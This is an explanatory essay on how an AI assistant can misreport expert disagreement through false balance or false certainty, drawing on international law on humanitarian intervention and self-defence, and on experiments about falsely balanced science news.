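# Answering Contested Legal and Moral Questions Without False Balance or False Certainty

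## False balance, false certainty and the rules on the use of force

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether one state may bomb another to stop a massacre. International lawyers call this humanitarian intervention, in which a state uses force to stop atrocities in another state without that state's consent. They argue most about cases where the United Nations Security Council has not authorized the force. There is real disagreement about whether the law allows it, but the two sides are not equally strong. An assistant can misreport the disagreement by presenting the sides as equally strong or by presenting the question as settled.

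It might answer: "Experts are divided. Many hold that states may use force to prevent mass killing, and many hold that only the Security Council can allow it. Both views have strong support in international law." This is false balance, which means presenting positions as more equally supported than they are. Claus Kress reports in the 2019 essay *On the Principle of Non-Use of Force in Current International Law* that the Group of 77, a bloc that has grown to 134 states, has declared repeatedly since 1999 that the law gives states no right to use force for this purpose without the Council's approval. The balanced answer omits that roughly two thirds of the world's governments reject such a right.

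Or it might answer, "No. The UN Charter forbids it, the only exceptions are self-defence and Security Council authorization, and no serious lawyer thinks otherwise." This is false certainty, because it presents the question as more settled than it is. Most of the answer is close to right, but the last clause is wrong. Britain has claimed since the 1990s that a state may lawfully use force, as a last resort, to avert a humanitarian catastrophe. When Russia asked the Security Council in 1999 to condemn NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, the Council refused by 12 votes to 3. That vote is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can vote against a condemnation without accepting the legal case for the bombing. Kress concludes that such a right has not become established, but that nobody can deny it today as confidently as they could in 1945.

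False balance and false certainty both misstate how much qualified people disagree, so an answer can contain either error and still get the law right. A court might agree with the flat "no", but that answer would still mislead the user about how much disagreement there is. A single answer can also contain both errors, for example by treating the ban on force as open to doubt and its application to last week's air raid as obvious. Researchers have studied false balance mainly in news coverage of science, where experiments can measure its effect on readers.

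### Four kinds of question

A question is settled when nearly everyone qualified to judge gives the same answer. The Security Council's power to authorize force to protect a population from genocide is settled in this sense. Kress writes that the power is no longer in doubt after a series of Council decisions in the 1990s and the UN General Assembly's endorsement in 2005. An assistant that gave half of its answer to a lone dissenter would create false balance.

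A question is partly settled when lawyers agree on part of the governing rule but dispute its limits or its application. For example, they agree that a state may fight back against an armed attack, but disagree about whether it may strike before the attack has begun and, if so, how close the attack must be. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describe this pattern, in which everyone accepts that a rule exists but its precise content, or the existence of exceptions to it, remains in dispute. Humanitarian intervention is also a partly settled question. An assistant is most likely to err in both directions on such questions, since it can present the agreed part of the rule as doubtful because the limits are disputed, or overlook the dispute because the agreed part is firm.

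Experts disagree about whether a state attacked by an armed group in a neighbouring country may strike the group there without the neighbour's consent, when the neighbour is too weak to stop the attacks. Kress sees no consensus in sight. One view is that the neighbour must have done something unlawful before it has to tolerate foreign strikes. The opposing view is that a state which claims sovereignty over a territory must tolerate a cross-border strike when nothing else can stop attacks from it. An assistant that presented either view as "the law" would be claiming a certainty that the profession does not have. Whether a question counts as settled also depends on how it is worded, since a state's right to defend itself is settled at its core but this narrower question about the same right is not.

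Some questions depend on values, and legal and factual knowledge can inform them but cannot answer them. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada asked whether bypassing a blocked Security Council or letting people be slaughtered while the Council stands by does more harm to international order. Historians and lawyers can say a good deal about what followed in past cases. But how much weight the legal order deserves against the lives at stake is a moral judgement, and expertise in treaty law gives nobody special authority over it. Some moral claims are not open in this way, such as the claim that the slaughter itself is wrong, which hardly anyone disputes.

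Political controversy is separate from expert disagreement. Russia's use of force in Crimea caused one of the bitterest international disputes of its decade, yet a large majority of the General Assembly condemned it as unlawful, and Kress calls the violation flagrant. Experts can also disagree about questions on which few people outside the profession have a view. In 2011 Germany sent an air force plane into Libya to evacuate its citizens after asking permission and receiving no reply, and lawyers disagree about whether so brief and harmless an entry counts as a "use of force". An assistant that judged expert disagreement by the level of public anger would falsely balance Crimea and make the evacuation question sound more settled than it is.

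### What the Charter allows

The rules on when a state may use military force, known as *jus ad bellum*, are separate from the rules on how armies must fight. The central text is the Charter of the United Nations, a 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the organization's purposes. Kress reports that lawyers no longer seriously contest that this ban covers force on foreign territory whatever its aim. For a long time, some argued that it did not apply to a state that bombs to stop a massacre, because such a state wants neither land nor control, but according to Kress that argument has largely disappeared. A state that wants to intervene therefore needs a recognized legal ground.

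The Security Council can authorize the use of force. Once it has determined under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may take military action under Article 42 if it considers that sanctions and other measures short of force would be inadequate. The drafters expected member states to put troops directly at the Council's disposal, but no state has ever done so. Since Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990, the Council has instead authorized willing states to act, as it did in 2011 to protect civilians in Libya. Under Article 27, such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, however grave the massacre it is meant to stop.

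Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" of a member that comes under armed attack. "Collective" means that other states may come to the victim's aid at its request. The defending state must report to the Council at once, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. This right doesn't help the people in the opening question, because a government that kills its own citizens has not attacked another state. No state can therefore act in self-defence or ask others to help it do so. Kress points out the uncomfortable result that the law recognizes a right of self-defence when someone attacks a warship but not when a government attacks its own population.

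The remaining ground is consent, which these articles do not mention. Lawyers accept in principle that foreign military action does not breach Article 2(4) if the state where it takes place agreed to it beforehand. France, for example, intervened in Mali in 2013 at the government's invitation. A government carrying out a massacre will rarely consent to intervention, but people may disagree about who the government is. In The Gambia, other states accepted that a newly elected president could invite outside forces to help him take office when his predecessor was reluctant to leave.

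In the hard case, the territorial state objects, a permanent member vetoes authorization, and nobody has attacked another state. Anyone who says the bombing is still lawful has to show that states have come to permit it through their actions and statements since 1945.

### How states make unwritten law

Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which annexes the International Law Commission's conclusions, requires separate evidence of the general practice and of its acceptance as law.

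The first element is practice, which includes what states do and say and, in some circumstances, what they refrain from doing. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted any particular length of time. The second element is *opinio juris*, a state's belief that a practice is legally required or permitted. Lawyers look for it in official statements, government legal opinions, diplomatic letters and similar sources. Silence can also count if a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

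The Commission's commentary shows why neither element is enough alone. States regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law obliges them to. The United Nations text calls a belief about what the law is or ought to be "mere aspiration" if there is no practice behind it.

Breaking a rule does not by itself weaken it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has observed that when a state acts against a recognized rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, it confirms the rule. A long list of invasions is therefore poor evidence that the ban on force is in dispute. Expressions of political support are not legal opinions either. After the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian targets in April 2018, a remarkable number of governments voiced support, but Kress notes that they did so largely in political terms. A foreign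 minister who calls a strike "understandable" has not said that it was lawful, so an assistant that counted the remark as a vote for legality would overstate the legal support for the strike.

Under the UN General Assembly text, the writings of leading scholars are a subsidiary means of finding out what the rules are, so they carry much less weight than the conduct and statements of governments. "Expert opinion" on a legal question can therefore mean the opinion of the states whose acceptance creates the rule or of the lawyers who describe it, and the two groups may be split differently.

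Lawyers also distinguish the law as it is (*lex lata*) from the law as someone thinks it should be (*lex ferenda*). In 1961 India took Goa and other enclaves from Portugal by force, and when critics cited the ban on force, India replied that ending colonial rule was a question of higher justice. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that the law already allowed the operation. Some supporters of humanitarian intervention argue in the same way. A person can consistently hold that the bombing would be illegal today and that the law should permit it. An assistant that quoted this person accurately, but as someone who believes a right of humanitarian intervention already exists, would create false balance. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because a government that wants a new right has good reason to claim that it already exists, and if enough other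 states accept the claim, the right will eventually become law.

### How an assistant's behaviour is set

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Its developer then trains it further towards the kind of answers the developer wants, and some developers publish a description of those answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a comparable document, which OpenAI writes mainly for human readers and uses as a target for training and testing.

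Often a business, called the operator, builds its own product on a developer's model and gives the model standing instructions that the user may never see. The developer sets the outer limits, the operator adjusts the model's behaviour within them, and the user can adjust it further as far as the operator allows. For example, Anthropic's rules would let a debate-practice site switch off Claude's default of offering balanced perspectives on controversial topics. OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that only an explicit instruction can change. The same model may therefore answer the massacre question differently in two products without malfunctioning in either.

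Published rules also do not guarantee behaviour. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match its own document, partly because training can lag behind the text and can never cover every situation. A model may also learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then answer unfamiliar questions badly. For example, a model that has learned to set out both sides of the abortion debate might do the same for the seizure of Crimea because both are political topics.

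Such habits matter more in an assistant than in a journalist. A reporter who falsely balances a story misleads the readers of that story, but other reporters covering the same events make different mistakes, and some get it right. A model repeats the same error in every conversation where the question comes up, possibly millions of times. Askell and colleagues argue that a system talking with so many people could have an outsized effect on society by nudging them towards its own views. They suggest treating a reply as a policy, by imagining a thousand different users sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. They are reasoning about a risk rather than measuring one, and their stated worry is about an assistant that pushes its opinions, but the argument applies just as well to an assistant that avoids having any. If a thousand people ask about the massacre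 and each reads that experts are evenly divided, they all get the same wrong idea of the law.

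## What experiments on false balance in science news found

Much of the worry about false balance goes back to *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), a study of 636 randomly sampled news stories about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Over that period, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, reported with growing confidence that human activity contributed to the warming. Of the 340 stories that dealt with the cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to that view and to the view that natural fluctuations explained the whole rise. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered the closest match to the science. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 reflected the scientists' view, but balanced coverage overtook it in 1990, as the issue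 became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources for reporters.

The second figure in the same paper deserves less trust. Boykoff and Boykoff found that 78% of newspaper stories about possible responses to warming balanced urgent or mandatory measures against cautious or voluntary ones. They called this bias too, because they believed scientists agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog critique, accepts that coverage of the science had a real problem but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. That objection seems right, since the choice between a mandatory limit and a voluntary scheme depends partly on values, and a reporter can set out several policies without misreporting the science.

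Christopher Clarke examined newspaper articles from 1998 to 2006 on the discredited link between vaccines and autism, and classed 60% of the British articles and 49% of the American ones as balanced, according to The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013). His "balanced" category included articles that mentioned neither side's claims, so the percentages overstate how often newspapers presented both sides.

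Climate coverage has since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% presented human activity as the main driver, about 6% gave false balance and about 4% played down or denied the human role. Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, just after someone hacked and released climate scientists' emails. Some conservative newspapers were much less accurate than the rest, such as Canada's *National Post* at 71%.

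The figures behind the fall from 53% to 6% are not directly comparable, because the later study covered different newspapers and included letters and editorials. McAllister and colleagues also cite research that still found false balance in some places. One study they cite found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage as those calling for it. Even so, they argue that people should stop citing the 2004 paper as a description of the press today.

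Experiments are needed to show how news coverage affects readers, because counting articles shows only what newspapers printed. Coverage might mislead readers about what experts think, change their own views of the issue, or change what they decide to do. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, someone can learn that 97% of climate scientists agree and still doubt them, or accept that a vaccine is safe and still not get it.

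### A full count of the experts, with and without comments

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested only what readers believe experts think, and made it as easy as he could for them to judge this correctly. He ran three experiments with 740 American online participants after exclusions. For each of ten unnamed films, a table showed how many critics had written positive, mixed and negative reviews. Five films had mostly good reviews and five had divided the critics. Some participants saw only the table, while others also saw excerpts from the most favourable and most hostile reviews, labelled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on the website that had collected the reviews.

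People who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effects in the three experiments were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). The effect was largest when Koehler made participants rate each excerpt before estimating the score, so that nobody could skip the excerpts. The difference in points was slight. In the first experiment, people who saw the excerpts gave the good films 88.4 on average, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the table. Koehler also excluded participants who barely distinguished good films from mediocre ones, which may have hidden part of the effect, because he was testing for that confusion.

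The excerpts had a much larger effect on people's general impression of the critics. At the end of the last film experiment, Koehler asked participants how much the critics had agreed. Those who had read ten pairs of clashing excerpts rated the agreement about one standard deviation lower than those who had seen only the tables. Some of them may have been judging the excerpts rather than the full set of reviews. Still, an assistant that added one quotation for and one against to every answer would repeatedly show its users the same pattern.

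Koehler's final experiment was closer to news coverage because it used the opinions of real economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements, along with the percentages of a panel of American economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel leaned heavily to one side on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, so the 2% who disagreed about the carbon tax got about as much space as the 93% who agreed.

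The comments clearly lowered perceived agreement on the lopsided statements and hardly changed it on the split ones. This difference accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers that the rest of the design left unexplained (a partial η² of .028). Whether the table came before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. Participants who read the comments also distinguished less sharply between lopsided and split statements when they judged whether economists agreed enough to guide government policy. But when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect of this kind. Perhaps people can remember a number and still have a weaker sense that the experts agree.

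### Why the count did not protect readers

Koehler offers several explanations, but he did not design his experiments to distinguish between them. One is that people are bad at allowing for how evidence was selected. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a prison guard. They knew the interviewers had picked him for his unusual cruelty, but they still judged prison guards in general by him. In the same way, a reader may know that a comment comes from the 2% and still give it the weight of an ordinary economist's opinion.

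Another possibility is that two opposed comments lead readers to sort opinion into two categories. People who do this tend to guess closer to an even split, and the table then only partly corrects their guesses. Or the conflict between the comments may make people feel unsure and therefore give less extreme answers. People who hear both sides of a court case predict the outcome less confidently than people who hear one side, even when hearing both makes their predictions more accurate.

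Koehler also considered whether the two comments cancel each other out and weaken the table's effect, as irrelevant information often does. He thinks this less likely because excerpts from two middling reviews, which said little and did not clash, did not blur the ratings in the same way. That evidence is weak, since the results for the group that read the middling excerpts fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

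The explanations suggest different remedies. If readers forget how a journalist chose the comments, a reminder might help. If the two boxes cause the problem, showing comments in proportion to expert opinion would make more sense.

### Articles that give no count

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, gave American adults a mock news article in which climate scientists presented evidence for human-caused warming and contrarian scientists then rejected it. The sample of 714 roughly matched the US population in age, gender and income. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The average estimate was 68.9% among people who saw no article and 63.5% among people who read the balanced article. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation and only just reached statistical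 significance (p = .046). The article most affected strong supporters of free markets.

The true figure is about 97%, so participants who had read nothing underestimated it by about 28 points. Reading one balanced article lowered estimates by another five points. If false balance in the press helped create the 28-point gap, it did so over years of coverage, which a single-article experiment can't reproduce.

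In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke randomly assigned 327 participants to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only claims for the link, one with only claims against it, or one on an unrelated subject. Readers of the balanced article were more likely to believe that experts were divided. A companion paper, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), reports a similar result for 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article thought experts were less certain that vaccines are safe.

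To separate the effect of contrarian views from that of the balanced format, Imundo and Rapp's *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021) presented contrarian views on climate change either alone or paired with the consensus view. Across three experiments, the contrarian views made participants think experts agreed less in both cases, so adding a scientist's answer did not cancel the effect. Whether the contrarian source had relevant expertise made no difference. On this evidence, an assistant could not safely rely on readers to notice that a dissenter it quotes is a politician rather than a climate scientist.

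Older results are less consistent. Koehler describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which readers found a news report less certain when it mentioned other studies with opposite results, but a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In another experiment, by Jensen and Hurley, a pair of conflicting articles raised uncertainty about one scientific issue and lowered it about another. The distortion is fairly well supported, but it is often small and does not always appear.

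### What readers believe and what they intend to do

People can perceive less agreement without changing what they believe about the issue. In the climate experiment by Cook and colleagues, readers of the balanced article accepted human-caused warming and supported climate policy slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, they cite an earlier study by McCright and colleagues in which balanced articles lowered both.

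The vaccine studies found effects on all three outcomes. In the experiment with 320 undergraduates, readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe and less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. Most undergraduates won't face that decision for years, so their answers only loosely predict what they will do. *Tipping the scales on false balance* (2013), a blog post about this research, reports that the balanced article reduced confidence in vaccines more than the article that argued only for the autism link. If so, readers may have discounted the obviously one-sided article and trusted the one that looked fair.

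Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) found larger shifts in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*. They told 887 participants, mostly German students, about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then showed them a mock television debate between vaccine deniers and advocates for science. Participants reported their attitudes and their intention to get vaccinated before and after watching. Both fell in all three experiments. The change in intention accounted for 19% to 31% of the relevant variation, far more than any effect in Koehler's economics experiment. However, these figures measure the damage done by deniers' arguments, not by balance itself, because every participant heard a denier speak.

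Existing opinions may explain part of the difference, since nobody has a prior view about a vaccine for an invented disease, but Americans have had decades to form one about climate change. In Cook's experiment, support for free markets alone accounted for about a third of the relevant variation in whether people accepted human-caused warming. One news article can do little to change a belief so closely tied to politics, but it may still change people's guesses about what scientists think.

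Under the gateway belief model, as Rode (2021) explains it, a rise in perceived scientific consensus predicts a rise in people's own belief in climate change and worry about it, which in turn predicts support for public action. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered perceived consensus, and lower perceived consensus went with weaker belief and less support for action. The evidence that misinformation lowered perceived consensus is stronger than the evidence that lower perceived consensus then weakened belief and support, because experimenters can randomly assign who reads the misinformation but not who ends up believing that scientists disagree. People who already doubt the climate evidence may be more likely to think that scientists doubt it too.

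### Telling readers where the weight lies

Some journalism researchers recommend a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence that tells readers which view most of the evidence or expert opinion supports. The reporter can still quote a dissenter but also has to say how many experts agree with the dissenter. Koehler notes that the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR adopted versions of this advice.

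Cook and colleagues compared a statement of scientific consensus with a warning about false debates. Before the balanced article, some participants read about studies that found 97% agreement among climate scientists. Others read how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public about scientific agreement, and another group read both texts. The last two columns below show average survey scores, with higher numbers meaning more acceptance or support.

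| What participants read | Estimated agreement among scientists | Acceptance of human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The warning brought estimates back to about where they would have been without the article. The consensus statement raised them well above that level, and adding the warning to it did not raise them further. The statement therefore served its literal purpose of informing people about scientists' views, but neither text had a statistically significant effect on acceptance or policy support.

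A consensus statement may do more on other subjects. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* compares 163 people who read that medical scientists agree about vaccines with 43 who did not. Those who read the statement gave higher estimates of scientific agreement (90% against 84%), were less inclined to believe that vaccines are linked to autism, and supported vaccination more. The experiment did not include a balanced article, so it measured the statement's effect only when no opposing view was presented.

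Imundo and Rapp placed their weight-of-evidence statement after the contrarian arguments. Participants who read it showed no drop in perceived agreement or in their own belief in climate change, and in some cases both rose. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports a more modest benefit from such statements, which removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims can create.

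These successes are consistent with Koehler's finding that readers who had precise numbers still went wrong, because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler tested whether comments do harm when readers already have the count, and found that they do some. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helps readers who have met contrarian arguments, and found that it helps a lot. Cook's experiment cannot show how much harm remained, because no group read the consensus statement without the balanced article. Estimates in the group that read both stopped at 86%, eleven points below the figure they had just seen, and the article may have caused some of that shortfall.

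The statement also seems less effective against direct attacks on the consensus. Cook and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues in which the misinformation was a petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees, that denied any scientific agreement on climate change. The petition cancelled the benefit of the consensus message. Cook's team suggests that their own article was easier to counter because it only implied disagreement. An assistant will meet both situations, since some users ask an open question and others cite the petition.

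### Outnumbering and warnings in broadcast debates

Producers of a television debate can signal the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid and colleagues compared a panel of three advocates and three deniers with a panel of five advocates and one denier. Viewers of the lopsided panel lost as much confidence in the vaccine as viewers of the even one. A small experiment with 101 students found weak evidence that the extra advocates helped when one of them answered the denier, but the effect did not appear in the next experiment, with 390 participants. In the third experiment, all the guests spoke, and the larger majority still made no difference.

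Inattention does not explain the failure, because about 80% of participants in the later experiments remembered exactly how many advocates had taken part, and the results were the same when the researchers analysed only those who remembered the panel correctly. A likelier reason is that the content of the debate never changed. The researchers divided a fixed set of arguments among however many people were speaking, so viewers heard the same case against the vaccine from one denier as from three. The result is also some evidence against the idea that choosing speakers in proportion to expert opinion would cure false balance, although Schmid's team measured attitudes and intentions and did not ask viewers what experts think.

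A warning worked better, but only in part. Some participants in the second and third experiments read a short explanation of false balance before the debate, while others read a neutral text about data protection. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage to attitudes, confidence in the vaccine and intention to get vaccinated. In the third, it again protected confidence and intention but had no significant effect on general attitudes. Where the warning's effects were significant, they were small, explaining about 2% to 4% of the relevant variation. A good reply from an advocate had larger effects in the same two experiments, explaining 6% to 15%.

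The warning explained that debates can be falsely balanced but left viewers to work out whether this one was. A broadcaster could easily reuse such a general warning, and its generality may also explain why it had so little effect. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, but they consider this possibility minor. Unlike the broadcaster, an assistant can answer a weak argument in the same reply that reports it.

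### Questions on which experts are split

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions minutes after one article or one debate. None checked whether anyone later went to a clinic, so the results on behaviour are about stated intentions. Geiger (2024) extended the tests of consensus messages to 27 countries on six continents, but such messages are only part of the problem that Koehler studied. His finding that comments distort people's perception of a count even when they can see it rests on four online experiments, all by him, which used films and economics rather than a subject on which people hold strong views.

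A more serious limit for anyone designing an assistant is that the experiments used topics, climate change and vaccine safety, with a known answer that nearly all experts share. Researchers chose such topics because they can't show that readers underestimate agreement without knowing how much there is. But on these topics, almost any change that makes readers more certain counts as an improvement. A consensus statement raised estimates of agreement among climate scientists from about 64% to 86%, which was more accurate only because the true figure was 97%. If the scientists had split 60 to 40, a statement with the same effect would have badly misled readers, and the researchers would have needed a different way of scoring the answers to notice.

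The only split questions in this research are Koehler's mediocre films and his two divided economics statements, which he used to see whether readers could tell them apart from the lopsided ones. Nobody in these experiments told readers that a divided profession had reached agreement. Researchers could test the effect of doing so with Koehler's materials. They could show people the minimum-wage panel, with 38% on one side and 36% on the other, add either two comments from the same side or a sentence claiming that economists largely agree, and measure how far readers overestimate the agreement. For now, the evidence on false certainty is much thinner than the evidence on false balance. Legal questions raise further difficulties, partly because they often come without any count of expert opinion.

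## What international lawyers agree and disagree about on intervention

The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) is probably the best substitute for a count of international lawyers' views on intervention. A committee of specialists from the association, a learned society, spent more than seven years on it. The members did not all agree with every sentence, but they believed that the text gave "a common general position on the current state of debate". They finished the report in April 2018, so it does not cover later wars. It describes opinion in phrases such as "most" and "increasing support" rather than in numbers.

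The committee did not represent the world's international lawyers evenly. Of the 38 members on its list, not counting alternates, seven were British, five were American and two were Brazilian. The list includes nobody from Africa, China or India. Kress was also a member and drafted part of the report, so agreement between his essay and the report is not independent confirmation. The table gives the committee's findings on six grounds for intervention.

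| Ground for using force | What lawyers broadly accept | What they dispute | Where the committee thought opinion stood in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council authorization | The Council can authorize force | How far a vaguely worded resolution reaches | Force without a resolution that authorizes it has no basis here |
| Self-defence before an attack | A distant threat is not enough | Whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent | Growing support for a narrow right, but no clear majority |
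| Self-defence against an armed group abroad | A victim may strike the host state if the group's attack legally counts as the host's own | Whether it may strike the group when the host is not responsible | Growing recognition of a right in some circumstances |
| Rescue of nationals | A rescue that involves fighting needs a legal ground | Whether an attack on citizens abroad is an attack on their state | Self-defence is the only ground with general support |
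| Consent | A government can invite foreign troops | Who the government is, and whether outsiders may join a civil war | Recent practice may favour helping governments in civil wars |
| Humanitarian intervention | It is lawful if the Council authorizes it | Whether custom allows it otherwise | Most scholars say no, and a minority disagrees |

### Authorization, consent and rescue

When the Security Council authorizes force, its resolutions use the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures", which lawyers accept usually includes military action. The committee firmly held that a resolution either authorizes force or does not, so no state can rely on an implied authorization. Most disputes are about wording that diplomats left vague to reach agreement. A clear majority of scholars rejected the American and British argument that older resolutions authorized the 2003 invasion of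 Iraq. The committee also suggested that broad readings of past resolutions may partly explain why some Council members would not authorize force in Syria in 2013.

A related claim is that the Council can approve an operation afterwards, for example by helping to restore order once the bombing has stopped. The committee doubted that this has ever happened. It also argued against the idea because Council members would be less willing to help after an illegal war if their help counted as endorsing the war.

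Rebels generally cannot invite foreign troops, although some lawyers would make exceptions for a people fighting for self-determination or for a mass uprising against an abusive regime. When two sides claim to be the government, some lawyers think consent must come from whoever controls most of the territory. Others think an elected or constitutional government can still give consent after losing that control. A government may also condemn foreign air strikes in public after approving them in private. Private consent can be valid, but somebody has to prove it existed, and an assistant that has seen only the public condemnation cannot rule it out.

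Some scholars argue that once unrest becomes a civil war, outsiders may not help either side unless the other side already has foreign help. Their usual reason is that a population should decide who governs it without foreign armies. The opposing argument is that states do intervene in practice. France fought for the government of Mali, and the United States and its allies fought for the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. The committee said only that these cases "might suggest" that such help is lawful. It was much more certain that no invitation can make war crimes legal.

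The committee separated evacuations of nationals from hostage rescues. An unopposed evacuation amid general unrest, like the German flight into Libya, may not be a use of force. A mission whose planners expect a fight clearly is one, and most lawyers think that only self-defence can justify it. They disagree about whether an attack on a state's citizens abroad counts as an armed attack on the state. The strongest example for those who say it does is the 1976 hijacking that ended at Entebbe in Uganda, where the hijackers released the other hostages and kept the Israelis. Those who disagree mainly worry that governments will use their citizens as a pretext, as critics said the United States did when it invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Some lawyers add that a state cannot hand out passports to people in a neighbouring country and then invade to protect them.

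### When a state may strike first

Every claim of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and lawyers do not fully agree on what counts as one. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force qualify. Critics thought the Court had set the threshold too high. The American government has argued that any gap between "force" and "armed attack" encourages aggressive states to use force just below the threshold, knowing that law-abiding victims can't respond with force. Others argue that if every illegal use of force justified a military response, small clashes would more easily become wars. The committee concluded that a gap may exist but must be narrow, because in practice states treat most force likely to cause casualties or serious damage as an armed attack.

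The Charter's English text allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally and conclude that no state may strike first. Others say that a state need not wait for the first missile to land, and point out that the French and Spanish texts are less strict about timing. They also rely on an exchange of letters about the *Caroline*, a ship that Canadian rebels were using when British forces attacked it in American territory in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and lawyers still quote this as the test for striking first.

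The American, British and Australian governments accept a right to act against an imminent attack, and in 2005 the UN Secretary-General wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats. A significant number of states, including Pakistan, Mexico and Turkey, objected to widening the right in this way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States claimed a much broader right to act against remote threats. Very few states supported it, and by 2016 the American government had returned to requiring an imminent attack.

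The committee found no clear majority of opinion on either side of the dispute over imminent attacks. It then gave its own cautious view that "there may be reason to accept" a right to strike first if objective signs show that a specific attack is about to happen. An assistant that quoted only this view would make the question sound more settled than the committee found it.

When a state has already been attacked, some lawyers would let it use force only to stop the attack in progress. Others, including the committee, would also let it prevent further attacks that it has good reason to expect, because otherwise an attacker could make each response illegal by pausing between strikes. A government's claim that it bombed "to prevent the next attack" may therefore be fairly ordinary or much disputed, depending on whether there was a previous attack.

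### Armed groups in states that are unwilling or unable to stop them

The question is harder when the attacker is an armed group based in another country. If the host state is legally responsible for the group's attack, the victim may defend itself against that state. Lawyers disagree about whether the victim may use force on the host's territory when the host is not responsible. Some governments have stressed that their strikes targeted a group and not the country it operates from, but the committee did not accept that this takes the strikes outside Article 2(4). Bombing a group's camp is still a use of force on the host's territory. The strikes are therefore legal only if the Security Council authorized them or the right of self-defence extends to attacks by groups.

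The main argument for extending the right of self-defence to attacks by non-state groups is that a state needs to be able to stop an attack whoever carries it out, and Article 51 of the UN Charter does not require the attacker to be a state. The main argument against is that a country that has attacked nobody would have to tolerate foreign bombing. Weak states are most at risk, since they are the least able to police their own territory or resist a stronger neighbour that claims they have failed to do so.

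Several governments try to answer that objection by saying that they may act only if the host is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. The committee treated this as part of the ordinary requirement that force be necessary. Where possible, the victim state must first give the host a chance to stop the attacks itself. If the host fails, the victim may strike, but only against the group and only as far as self-defence requires. The committee said explicitly that the test adds a condition and does not create a new right. The test does not remove the objection, though, because in practice the state that wants to strike is usually the first to decide whether the host has failed.

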